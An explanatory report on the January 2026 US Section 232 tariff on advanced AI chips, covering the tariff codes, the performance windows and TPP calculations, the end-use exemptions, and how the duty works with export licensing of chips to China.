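# What the US semiconductor tariff covered and exempted in August 2026

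## Section 232 and the origins of the January 2026 chip tariff

On 14 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which placed a 25% import duty on a small group of advanced computing chips and on machines that contain them. The duty took effect the next day. The chips are AI accelerators, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Most domestic buyers could avoid the duty because the proclamation exempts seven kinds of use inside the United States, including use in large AI data centers.

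Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that the government has found to threaten national security. The proclamation also left open a much wider semiconductor tariff, known as phase two, which was still only a possibility in late August 2026.

### How an import duty works

An import duty is a tax on goods entering a country, and the importer pays it. In the United States, the importer is usually the company buying the goods or the American arm of the company that made them. It declares to US Customs and Border Protection what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth, and it owes the duty on that basis. A foreign manufacturer that is not the importer does not pay the duty, though it may bear part of the cost by lowering its price. The importer may also pass the cost on to its customers.

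The chip duty is ad valorem, meaning it is charged as a percentage of the declared value. At 25%, an importer pays $50,000 on a server declared at $200,000.

The rate on a good depends on its tariff code in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States. The schedule sorts all goods into chapters, headings and subheadings, and sets an ordinary rate for each good. The ordinary rate for computers and their parts is generally zero, so almost all the duty importers pay on them comes from special tariffs that presidents have added.

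Those additions go into chapter 99 of the schedule. The Trade Act of 1974 authorizes the president to write them in, and Trump did so in the annex to Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The annex created heading 9903.79.01, whose rate is the ordinary duty plus 25%. An importer of a taxed good therefore declares both the good's ordinary code and the chapter 99 heading.

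The declaration requirement covers more products than the duty does. The annex lists three ordinary tariff codes, and the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that importers of any product under those codes must declare whether the duty applies. If a product falls outside the performance windows, the ranges of computing speed and memory bandwidth that define a covered chip, importers declare it under heading 9903.79.02 and pay only the ordinary rate. Each exempt use also has its own heading.

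### Chips, servers and laptops

People call all of this a "chip tariff", but three different kinds of goods are at issue, and customs law treats them differently.

A bare chip is a finished integrated circuit that has not yet been mounted in anything. It ordinarily falls in chapter 85, among electrical goods. An accelerator board carries an AI accelerator with its memory and power circuits, and a server is a complete machine that may hold several such boards. Both usually fall in chapter 84, under the headings for computers and computer parts. Finished devices such as laptops, phones and game consoles contain many chips, but each type of device has its own code.

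Section 232 allows the president to act against an imported article and its "derivatives". In the chip case, a derivative is a good made from or containing a semiconductor, such as a server or laptop. The January annex lists three codes for computer units and parts, and laptops enter under a code not listed there. If a server contains a covered accelerator, the 25% tariff applies to the server's full value, because the annex has no rule for taxing the chip separately.

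Small differences in classification can put similar goods under different laws. The trade lawyer James Ransdell points out in *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) that the separate US tariffs on Chinese semiconductors cover only codes in chapters 28, 38 and 85. They do not overlap with the January duty.

### The Section 232 procedure

The text of Section 232 stands in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title. The steps are these:

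1. The Secretary of Commerce opens an investigation into imports of some article. Another department or an interested party, such as a company, can request one, or the Secretary can start it unprompted. The Secretary must notify and consult the Secretary of Defense.
2. Within 270 days the Secretary reports to the president on whether the imports threaten to impair national security, and recommends action or inaction.
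3. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and, if so, what to do and for how long.
4. The president must carry out the chosen action within 15 days of deciding on it. He also has 30 days to give Congress his reasons in writing.
5. If the action is to negotiate an agreement limiting the imports, and 180 days pass without one, the president must take whatever further action he deems necessary or publish his reasons for taking none. The same rule applies if an agreement exists but fails.

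The statute does not define "national security" or a threat to it. It gives a broad list of factors to consider, which the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) divides into defense factors, such as the capacity of domestic industry to meet military needs, and economic ones, such as unemployment and lost investment. Unlike several other trade laws, Section 232 does not require the government to show that a foreign country traded unfairly or that an American industry suffered injury.

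For most of the law's history, the government rarely used it. Between 1962 and 1995 it opened 24 investigations or related actions and found a threat in eight, seven of which concerned petroleum. It opened two more between 1995 and the start of Trump's first term in 2017. The Congressional Research Service counts 13 opened by Trump's second administration by the start of September 2026. Trump had announced the conclusions of nine of these, and the administration found a threat in all nine.

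William Reinsch, a trade specialist, notes in CSIS's *Section 232 Explained* that there is no penalty for missing the Section 232 deadlines and that the administration had missed a growing number of them. He also thinks Section 232 tariffs will be the hardest of Trump's tariffs to defeat in court, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on national security.

The president can depart from Commerce's recommendations, and only the president's action changes what an importer owes. In 2025, for example, Commerce proposed a 30% duty on semi-finished copper products, and Trump set 50%. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to the Section 232 Report* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, uses the copper case to explain that such recommendations have no legal force of their own.

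The president can also change a Section 232 action later. Trump first imposed steel and aluminum duties under Section 232 in 2018, then granted exemptions, agreed quotas with some countries and raised rates on others. He has modified the duties again since 2025, and they now cover products containing the metals (Congressional Research Service, *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum*, 2026). He also modified the August 2025 copper duties in April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Section 232 National Security Tariffs on Copper Imports*, 2026). Importers sued over one of the steel changes, arguing that the president had acted after his statutory time had run out. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, ruled for the government in 2021 and accepted that a president may adjust measures over time as part of a continuing plan. The legal basis in Proclamation 11002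 likewise includes a "plan of action, with adjustments over time". This wording matters for phase two because any wider tariff would come long after the original 90 days.

### The Commerce investigation and its findings

Commerce opened the semiconductor investigation on 1 April 2025 and asked for public comments two weeks later, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Section 232 National Security Investigation* (2025). The investigation covered bare wafers, older "legacy" chips, leading-edge chips, and chipmaking machines and their components. It also covered derivative products, which Commerce described as downstream goods containing semiconductors, "such as those that make up the electronics supply chain", a description broad enough to include laptops and game consoles. Commerce asked, among other things, how much of each type of chip American plants could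 supply, how far foreign subsidies distorted the market, and whether tariffs or quotas were necessary. It received 207 comments through the government's comment website.

The Secretary sent the report to Trump on 22 December 2025, five days before the 270-day deadline. Its contents are known mainly from the summary in Proclamation 11002. The Secretary found that the United States could not make enough chips, or enough of certain chipmaking tools, to meet its own demand. Radar, missile guidance and electronic warfare all depend on semiconductors, as do all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. The country uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures only approximately 10 percent of the chips it requires".

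That last figure is easy to misread because the proclamation does not define "fully manufactures". The phrase presumably leaves out chips that an American plant fabricates and then ships abroad for packaging. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026) uses a different measure, the American share of the world's chip fabrication, and puts it at less than one in eight. Ten percent of a quarter of world demand would be only about 2.5% of the world total. The figures could still be consistent if much of what American plants fabricate is finished or sold abroad, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing how Commerce counted.

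The Secretary also concluded that imports of chips for AI threatened national security when they did not contribute to building up the American technology supply chain. On this view, the threat depends partly on what happens to a chip after it arrives, which explains why the same accelerator can owe the January duty of 25% or nothing, depending on its use.

Commerce does not appear to have published the report by late August 2026. Section 232 requires it to publish everything in the report that is neither classified nor proprietary, but sets no deadline. Ransdell and White & Case both found no public copy in January. In late July, the *Section 232 Investigations* page of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security listed only a start date for the semiconductor case, but a report date for most of the older cases from 2018 on. This is weak evidence by itself, because the page also listed only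 start dates for the other investigations opened since 2025.

A better clue to the delay is that Commerce told GAO it would publish its copper report "following the conclusion of presidential action". If it takes the same view of chips, publication could wait until Trump has decided what to do about phase two. Some senators have tried to force publication. In March 2026, Ron Wyden offered an amendment in the U.S. Senate that would have required Commerce to release, within a day of enactment, every Section 232 report completed since Trump's return to office. The U.S. Senate's *Section 232 Public Transparency Act* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would set a publication deadline.

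### The two-phase plan

Commerce recommended acting in two phases. In phase one, the government would continue trade negotiations that might strengthen the American chip industry and would immediately impose a 25% duty on "a very narrow category of semiconductors" important to the administration's AI policy. Chips imported to help build up the American technology supply chain would be exempt. In phase two, after the negotiations concluded, the government would impose broader tariffs "at a rate of duty that is significant". Companies investing in American chip production could qualify for lower tariffs through an offset program.

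Trump carried out phase one on 14 January, well before his 90 days ran out in March, by ordering the negotiations and imposing the duty with its exemptions. He committed to much less on phase two. Under Proclamation 11002, he "may consider imposing significant tariffs", depending on how the talks go. Ransdell noted at the time that the immediate measures closely match Commerce's phase one, but that the president does not expressly adopt the whole plan. Phase two is therefore a possibility rather than a scheduled tariff. White & Case add that any wider duty would need a further proclamation to enter the tariff schedule.

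Trump's clause also gives him more room than Commerce's recommendation. According to the proclamation's summary, Commerce recommended broader tariffs on semiconductors after negotiations had concluded. Trump reserved the option of tariffs on semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and derivative products, and tied them to the "status or resolution" of the talks, so he need not wait for the talks to end. A duty on laptops would go well beyond the January measure, but it would fall within what he said he might do.

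The negotiations produced an early agreement with Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place. The Commerce Department announced it on 15 January. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* describes it as a tariffs-for-investment agreement, under which Taiwanese companies would get better treatment under Section 232 according to how much production capacity they planned and completed in the United States. Trump had asked for a report on all the negotiations within 90 days, or by 14 April 2026. The 180 days that Section 232 allows for reaching an agreement, counted from the proclamation, ended on 13 July. It is unclear whether that deadline required him to do anything more, since he had imposed a duty alongside the talks and had reached at least one agreement.

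He had also told Commerce to update him by 1 July on the market for data-center chips so that he could decide whether to modify the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported on 27 August that no such update had been published.

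## Which chips and machines the 25% duty covered

Importers owe the 25% chip duty on a good that meets two conditions, unless one of the seven end-use exemptions applies. The good must fall under one of three tariff codes for computers and computer parts. It must also be, or contain, a logic chip (one that carries out calculations rather than storing data) whose computing speed and memory bandwidth lie within one of the performance windows.

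Based on the manufacturers' published figures, the duty covered very few AI accelerators, among them AMD's MI325X and the main version of Nvidia's H200. Their immediate predecessors have too little memory bandwidth to be covered, and the newer chips checked below are too fast, so the duty did not apply to some of the most powerful accelerators on the market.

### The three tariff codes

The annex to Proclamation 11002 lists three subheadings, all with an ordinary duty rate of zero:

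| Code | What the tariff schedule puts there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, with or without storage, input or output units in the same housing, except those under 8471.41 and 8471.49 | Servers, AI server racks, desktop PCs without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Units that no other subheading of 8471 names |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards, graphics cards |

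The schedule's term for a computer is "automatic data processing machine". The US International Trade Commission's *Chapter 84*, which covers machinery, defines this as a machine that can store a program, run programs the user chooses, do arithmetic, and make logical decisions during a run without human intervention.

Complete servers fall under 8471.50, an important code for AI hardware. Importers can ask US Customs for a ruling letter on how to classify a product, and several recent letters show how broad this code is. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a letter dated 31 March, applies it to the GB300 NVL72, a full rack of AI hardware. The rack holds 18 trays, each with two central processors and four graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip in most AI accelerators.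 It also contains cooling, power and networking equipment. Each tray also falls under 8471.50 by itself.

The same tariff code also covers much less powerful machines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied it to a server in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) and to gaming PCs from Canada in *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026). The code therefore does little to limit the duty to AI equipment, and most of the narrowing comes from the performance windows.

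White & Case's summary of the proclamation mislabels 8471.50 as parts and accessories, which is the description of 8473.30. A reader who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that the duty did not cover whole servers.

The wording of 8471.50 leaves out some complete computers. Tariff Check, a website that reproduces the schedule, shows a separate code, 8471.49, for computers "entered in the form of systems". The schedule's notes define such a system as having at least a central processing unit, an input unit such as a keyboard and an output unit such as a screen. On this wording, a workstation containing an H200 could avoid the duty if it entered as a system with its keyboard and monitor, because 8471.49 is not in the annex. This would rarely apply to data-center servers, which do not normally come with a keyboard or monitor.

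Accelerator boards fall under the duty through tariff code 8473.30. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) applied that code to a graphics unit that sits outside the computer. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Judge Wang (2026) of the Court of International Trade ruled on 27 January 2026 that Nvidia boards for cryptocurrency mining, which Atlas Power had imported from China in 2021, were computer parts under 8473.30. Each board carried a GPU, eight gigabytes of memory and supporting components, and worked only when connected to a computer with a central processor. The government had argued that the boards belonged under 8543.90.68, a code in the electrical chapter.

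The dispute concerned the separate tariffs on Chinese goods, but the ruling supports treating accelerator boards as goods the chip duty can cover, since 8543.90 is not in the annex either. Wang also noted that the parties used "GPU" for both the chip and the whole board. People use "H200" for both too, and the difference can determine whether the duty applies to an import, because a bare chip falls under another code.

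### The performance windows

A good under one of the three codes owes the duty only if it is or contains a chip inside one of these windows:

| | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower window | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 GB/s |
| Upper window | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 GB/s |

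The duty covers a chip only if its TPP and bandwidth both fall within the same window. It doesn't cover a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, for example, because the TPP fits one window and the bandwidth fits the other.

The upper limits are unusual, because a rule aimed at powerful chips would ordinarily set only a minimum. This duty does not cover a chip that is too fast or one that falls in the gap between the windows. *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), a guide from a customs brokerage, describes the result as "a pair of narrow slots". The slots fit two chips that the administration had decided to let companies sell to China, as the next section explains.

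### How to calculate TPP

TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the size of the numbers it handles. The annex gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate operation, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula has a 2 in it because manufacturers count each of these steps as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore usually the figure already printed on the datasheet, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraFLOPS (the same for numbers with fractional parts). That leaves a simpler sum:

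TPP = datasheet speed × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. Chips generally calculate faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. In the annex's example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Datasheets list many speeds for one chip, so the annex also specifies which one to use. This is the chip's theoretical maximum, even if the chip runs slower in practice, and the annex assumes it to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. If different bit lengths give different TPPs, the highest TPP counts.

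The speed used to calculate TPP must also be the one for dense matrices. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a grid of numbers, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. In the common 2:4 scheme, at least two of every four values are zero, and the advertised speed doubles. For its MI350X at 8 bits, AMD lists about 9.2 petaFLOPS with sparsity and 4.6 petaFLOPS (4,600 teraFLOPS) without it, and only the lower figure counts towards TPP.

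Under the annex, TPP is the sum for all the processing units on one integrated circuit, not for all the circuits in a machine. The importer of a server with eight accelerators therefore tests each chip separately, and the number of accelerators does not affect whether the server falls within a window.

Memory bandwidth is the total rate at which data can move between the logic chip and its DRAM, the working memory. It includes DRAM in the same package as the logic chip, such as high-bandwidth memory, and DRAM beside it on the board. It excludes memory that the chip reaches remotely over an interconnect. Datasheets usually give bandwidth in terabytes per second, and one terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes.

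### The calculation for seven accelerators

Applying these rules to published specifications gives the following results. The speeds are the dense ones.

| Accelerator | Speed × bit length | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Inside the lower window |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 1,670.5 × 8 | 13,364 | 4,800 | Outside: TPP too low |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
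| AMD MI325X | 2,614.8 × 8 | 20,918 | 6,000 | Inside the upper window |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614.8 × 8 | 20,918 | 5,300 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Outside: above both windows |
| AMD MI350X | 9,227.5 × 6 | 55,365 | 8,000 | Outside: above both windows |

An importer could easily miscalculate the H200's TPP. Nvidia lists the SXM version at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers. AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), a cloud provider's copy of the specifications, notes in a footnote that this speed is "with sparsity". The speed without sparsity is half that, 1,979 teraFLOPS, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP. An importer who overlooked the footnote would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the chip was too fast to owe the duty.

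The White House names the H200 as a taxed chip without distinguishing between the two versions Nvidia sells. The SXM is a module for servers built around Nvidia's own multi-GPU boards. The NVL is a slower card for lower-power, air-cooled servers, rated at 3,341 teraFLOPS with sparsity. Its TPP is about 13,364, roughly 4.5% below the bottom of the lower window, so it appears to be outside the duty. Nvidia marks its H200 specifications as preliminary, so an importer relying on this result would want a current figure on file.

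The MI325X falls within the upper window, which covers only chips with a TPP above 20,800, but AMD's rounded speed puts it exactly on that limit. AMD lists a peak 8-bit speed of 2.6 petaFLOPS, or 2,600 teraFLOPS, which gives 20,800 when multiplied by 8. Source Code's *AMD Instinct MI325X*, a retailer's product page, lists a more precise speed of 653.7 teraFLOPS for a longer number format called TF32. The chip's 8-bit speed is four times that, or 2,614.8 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 20,918. That is near the middle of the 300-point window and agrees with the White House's choice of the MI325X as its other example. The chip's memory bandwidth, which AMD lists as 6 terabytes per second, is also in the middle of the permitted range.

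These two taxed chips, the H200 SXM and the MI325X, each differ from an older chip only in memory. The H100 SXM has the same rated 8-bit speed as the H200 SXM, according to Nvidia's H100 datasheet, but the H100's memory is too slow for the lower window. The MI300X likewise matches the MI325X in rated speed. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on computing hardware, describes the MI325X as a "memory bump" to the MI300X. Importers of the H100 and MI300X therefore don't owe the 25% duty.

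The B200, from the generation after the H200, is outside the duty whether its published speed is dense or sparse. *nvidia dc chips comparison*, by the-dsvolk, lists 4,500 teraFLOPS at 8 bits and labels the speed as sparse, though it appears to be the dense one. The TPP is 36,000 if the speed is dense, far above both windows, and 18,000 if it is sparse, in the gap between them.

The MI350X illustrates the rule about using the highest TPP. Its TPP is about 36,900 at 8 bits but 55,365 at 6 bits, because the chip handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, at 9.2 petaFLOPS. Either figure gives the same result for this chip, but the choice could change the result for one near the edge of a TPP window.

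The table does not list every accelerator. It omits Nvidia's GH200, which combines a central processor with a GPU as fast as the one in the H200 SXM. Nvidia has advertised a bandwidth of about 4.9 terabytes per second for the version with 144 gigabytes of GPU memory, which would put that version inside the lower window too. The White House does not mention the GH200, but an importer could still owe the duty because coverage depends on a chip's specifications, not on the White House's examples.

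### Servers that contain a covered chip

The duty covered some servers from its first day in January. The annex covers a qualifying chip or "an article that contains a logic integrated circuit" of that kind, and servers fall under 8471.50, so a server containing an H200 SXM was taxable. Some later coverage implies that servers were not yet covered. Stan, for example, describes the possible wider tariff as one that would "reach servers rather than just the chips inside them", though it could extend the duty to many more servers.

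The importer owes the duty on the whole machine. Under the filing instructions in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), importers report the value of the product under its ordinary code and are not asked to break it down by component.

Suppose a company imports a server with eight H200 SXM modules and declares it at $320,000. The modules account for $256,000 of that, and the case, central processors, storage, networking and power supplies for the other $64,000. (These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If no exemption applies:

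- Duty on the whole server: 25% × $320,000 = $80,000
- Duty if only the modules were taxable: 25% × $256,000 = $64,000

Taxing the whole machine adds $16,000, or 25% of the value of the ordinary components. Based on Nvidia's published figures, the same server with eight H200 NVL cards would owe no chip duty.

The annex sets no minimum share for the covered chip, so one qualifying accelerator makes the entire server taxable, even if the chip accounts for a small part of the price. The March ruling treated a GB300 rack as a single good, including its cooling system, power module and network switch. That rack's GPUs are too fast for either window, but if a rack of H200 SXM servers entered as one good in the same way, the duty would apply to its cooling and networking equipment too.

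This gives importers a reason to ship parts separately. In the example above, a company that imported the eight modules alone would declare them under 8473.30 and owe $64,000. The rest of the server, arriving without a covered chip, would owe nothing extra, so the company would save $16,000. This might not work if everything arrived together, because under the notes in USITC's *Section XVI*, which covers the machinery and electrical chapters, separate components meant to perform one function together can count as a single machine.

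Assembling a server in a country with a trade agreement does not reduce the 25% duty. Customs found that the GB300 rack, assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese trays, qualified for preferential terms under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. Those terms affect only the ordinary duty, which was already zero. The annex adds the 25% on top of any preferential rate and applies to goods from all countries. An H200 SXM rack assembled the same way in Mexico would therefore owe as much as one shipped directly from Taiwan.

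Importers of covered products can still use chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which gives some relief for goods such as those returning to the United States after repair abroad. The exception is subheading 9802.00.60, which ordinarily limits duty on certain American metal goods sent abroad for processing. Customs charges the chip duty on the full value of goods under that subheading.

### What the definition left out

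The duty did not cover most semiconductors or most products containing them. Some had a tariff code that the annex did not list, while others had a listed code but contained no chip within the specified ranges.

| Good | Usual place in the tariff schedule | Why it was outside the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chips, including AI processors | 8542 | Code not listed |
| Memory chips | 8542 | Code not listed, and not a logic chip |
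| Memory modules for computers | 8473.30 | No chip inside the windows |
| Laptops | 8471.30 | Code not listed |
| Phones and network switches | 8517 | Code not listed |
| Game consoles | Chapter 95 | Code not listed |
| Gaming and other desktop PCs | 8471.50 | No chip inside the windows |
| Chipmaking machines | Mainly 8486 | Code not listed |

Bare chips are the most surprising omission, since the annex refers to "a logic integrated circuit". They are left out because of the schedule's rules on parts. Under the notes to section XVI, a part that has its own heading in chapter 84 or 85 is classified there, with a few listed exceptions. Integrated circuits have their own heading, 8542, so even a processor made only for servers falls under it rather than under 8473.30 as a computer part. Gastelum also concludes that heading 8542 is outside the measure.

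A company that imported unmounted H200 processors and fitted them to boards at an American factory would therefore avoid the duty without needing an exemption. If it imported the same processors on finished modules, it could owe 25%. This difference would reward assembly in the United States, one of the proclamation's stated aims, but it is unclear from the annex whether its drafters intended that. The effect may be small, since companies commonly ship accelerators as finished modules or inside servers.

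The duty also applies to the memory on a covered module. An H200, for example, carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the same package as its processor, so the importer pays duty on the value of both. An importer would owe no duty on the memory if it were shipped alone.

Heading 8471 covers laptops but not phones, because the notes to chapter 84 exclude equipment for sending and receiving voice, images or other data. The same rule excludes the switches that connect servers in a data center if they are imported separately. The notes also exclude printers, monitors and loudspeakers. Game consoles are in chapter 95, with toys and games, and the notes to section XVI exclude that chapter's goods from the machinery and electrical chapters.

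Trump did not tax chipmaking equipment in January, although Commerce had investigated it too. The tariff schedule classifies chipmaking machines only under heading 8486, which covers equipment for slicing wafers, printing circuit patterns with light, etching and packaging. Much of the testing equipment is in chapter 90. Neither heading 8486 nor chapter 90 appears in the annex.

A desktop PC needs more checking than a laptop because it can share code 8471.50 with an AI server. Its importer has to establish that nothing inside falls within the windows. Gastelum says a commercial invoice is not enough to show this and advises importers to keep the manufacturer's specification sheet with their customs records. An ordinary PC is easy to check because its processor and graphics card fall far below both windows.

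Extending the duty to servers with B200 chips would require only new performance limits, because the annex already lists the code for these servers. To tax laptops, phones or consoles, the president would have to add new codes and drop or loosen the performance test, because none of these devices contains a chip like the H200.

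## Why the duty fell mainly on chips bound for China

The exemptions in Proclamation 11002 cover most of the reasons an American company would have for importing an H200 or an MI325X. That leaves the duty mainly on chips that enter the United States only for testing before going on to China. A Commerce Department export rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026 along with the duty, requires this stop. Nvidia reported in late August that it had shipped few chips this way because the Chinese government restricted the sales. There is no public figure for how much duty the US government had collected.

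### The president's 25% share

The government's plan to take a share of chip sales to China predates the duty. In August 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip than the H200, if the company paid the government 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted a ban on AMD's MI308, and that legal experts were asking whether the deal was an unconstitutional tax on exports.

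On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for stronger chips. JD Supra (2026), a site that carries law firms' analyses, describes it as permission to sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. It was unclear what the 25% would be a share of. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) interprets it as a share of revenue, while the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it "an unspecified sum of money". Trump said the United States was getting "25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

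A direct charge on exports would have conflicted with the Constitution. Heise's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that a security review in the United States was meant to avoid this problem by letting the government collect the money as an import duty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House described the same mechanism, in which the chips would come from Taiwan for a security review and the government would collect its 25% as a tariff when they arrived.

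### The January export rule

Companies need a license to export an H200 to China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, presumed it would refuse one. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Case-by-case review does not guarantee a license. The bureau expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

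An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- **American supply.** The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume.** The total computing performance exported to China and Macau can be at most half of what the company has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- **Users.** The chips must not go to military users, and the applicant has to list any remote customers in China and certain other countries who will rent computing time on them.
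- **Testing.** An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the license application states. It can test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in the deal, and do the work in the "customs territory of the United States".

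The new policy covers only exports from the United States. If Nvidia sent an H200 straight from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer, the presumption of denial would still apply, so a company that wants a realistic chance of a license has to bring the chips through the United States first.

The bureau explains why the laboratory should be independent but not why it must test the chips in the US. A US-headquartered laboratory could presumably measure the same specifications in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the real purpose of the US stop is to let the government collect its 25%. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gives a different reason for allowing the sales at all, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

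### How the testing stop makes the duty payable

For an H200 module that meets the performance test, the route works like this:

1. The company imports the finished module from Taiwan. Testing a product for an export license does not obviously fit any of the seven exempt uses, so the importer declares it under heading 9903.79.01 and pays 25% of its value.
2. The laboratory tests the batch and certifies the results, which the exporter sends to the bureau.
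3. The module leaves for China under the license, and the US government keeps the duty.

Importers can normally claim drawback, a refund of duty, when they export the goods again, but clause 6 of the proclamation rules this out. On a module with a declared value of $32,000, the duty is $8,000, and drawback would return most or all of that on export. Without clause 6, the duty would have raised almost nothing from the China trade.

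Companies can also ordinarily avoid duty on goods in transit by using a foreign-trade zone, a site in the United States where they can hold or process imports without paying duty until the goods enter the American market. Goods exported from a zone generally never owe duty. But customs law treats these zones as outside the customs territory for duty purposes, so testing chips in a zone does not appear to satisfy the export rule. The proclamation separately requires covered goods in a zone to keep the status they had on arrival, which prevents importers from lowering the duty by processing them into a different product there.

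The same chip can therefore face quite different treatment depending on its route:

| Route of an H200 inside the performance windows | Export license for China | Chip duty |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a large US AI data center | Not needed | None, exempt use |
| Taiwan directly to China | Presumption of denial | None, because it never enters the United States |
| Taiwan to a US laboratory, then China | Case-by-case review | 25%, with no refund |
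| A US factory to China, if one made it | Case-by-case review | None, because it is not an import |

The duty does not match a 25% share of sales exactly. Customs charges it on the value declared at import, which could be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If a module entered at $20,000 and sold for $32,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 16% of the sale. (These prices are invented.)

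The export rule and the duty also differ in which chips they cover. The rule sets only upper limits, while the duty also has lower ones. An H100 is eligible for case-by-case review but has too little memory bandwidth to be subject to the duty, so Nvidia could in principle send one through the same laboratory without paying the 25%. The same would be true of the slower H200 NVL, based on its published specifications. However, Nvidia (2026) writes in its quarterly report of 26 August that "any H200s" shipped under the licensing program are subject to the tariff.

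### The proclamation's text and its inferred purpose

Proclamation 11002 imposes the duty on covered chips whose import "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain", and then lists the exempt uses. It does not mention China or re-export, and the White House fact sheet does not mention China either.

The link to China is a well-supported inference. White & Case infer from the performance windows, the exemptions and the simultaneous export rule that the duty is aimed at H200 and MI325X chips that enter the US for testing and then go to China. Morgan Lewis also connect the duty to the earlier announcement on H200 sales. The White House's own description of a 25% tariff on chips arriving for review is better evidence than either firm's analysis, because the government designed the measure.

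The proclamation has no test for whether chips are "not intended for use in the United States", so White & Case's summary of the duty in those terms goes slightly too far. A company that imported an H200 to test it and then sent it to Canada could owe the duty. An established company with a small American data center could owe it too, because the data-center exemption requires more than 100 megawatts of new load. The Congressional Research Service is more careful and says it is unclear whether any chips for domestic use will be taxed.

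### The export-tax argument

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has also struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents for exported goods, and taxes on marine insurance for export shipments, because these directly burdened exporting. It has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a tax on corporate income.

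Critics want courts to look at how the chip duty works in practice. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, the lawyer Vivian Dong (2026) compares it to the insurance tax. The government requires chips exported to China to stop in the United States, and it charges the duty there. The chips would probably not enter the country otherwise. Fritz (2026), writing for the trade-policy monitor Global Trade Alert, also calls the combination of licensing, testing and import duty an export tax. He argues that ordinary protectionism does not fully explain it, since no American factory can make the H200.

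The drawback ban fits this reading but is weak evidence for it on its own. Trump's Section 232 duties on steel and aluminum also rule out drawback, and few people think those duties were designed to tax exports.

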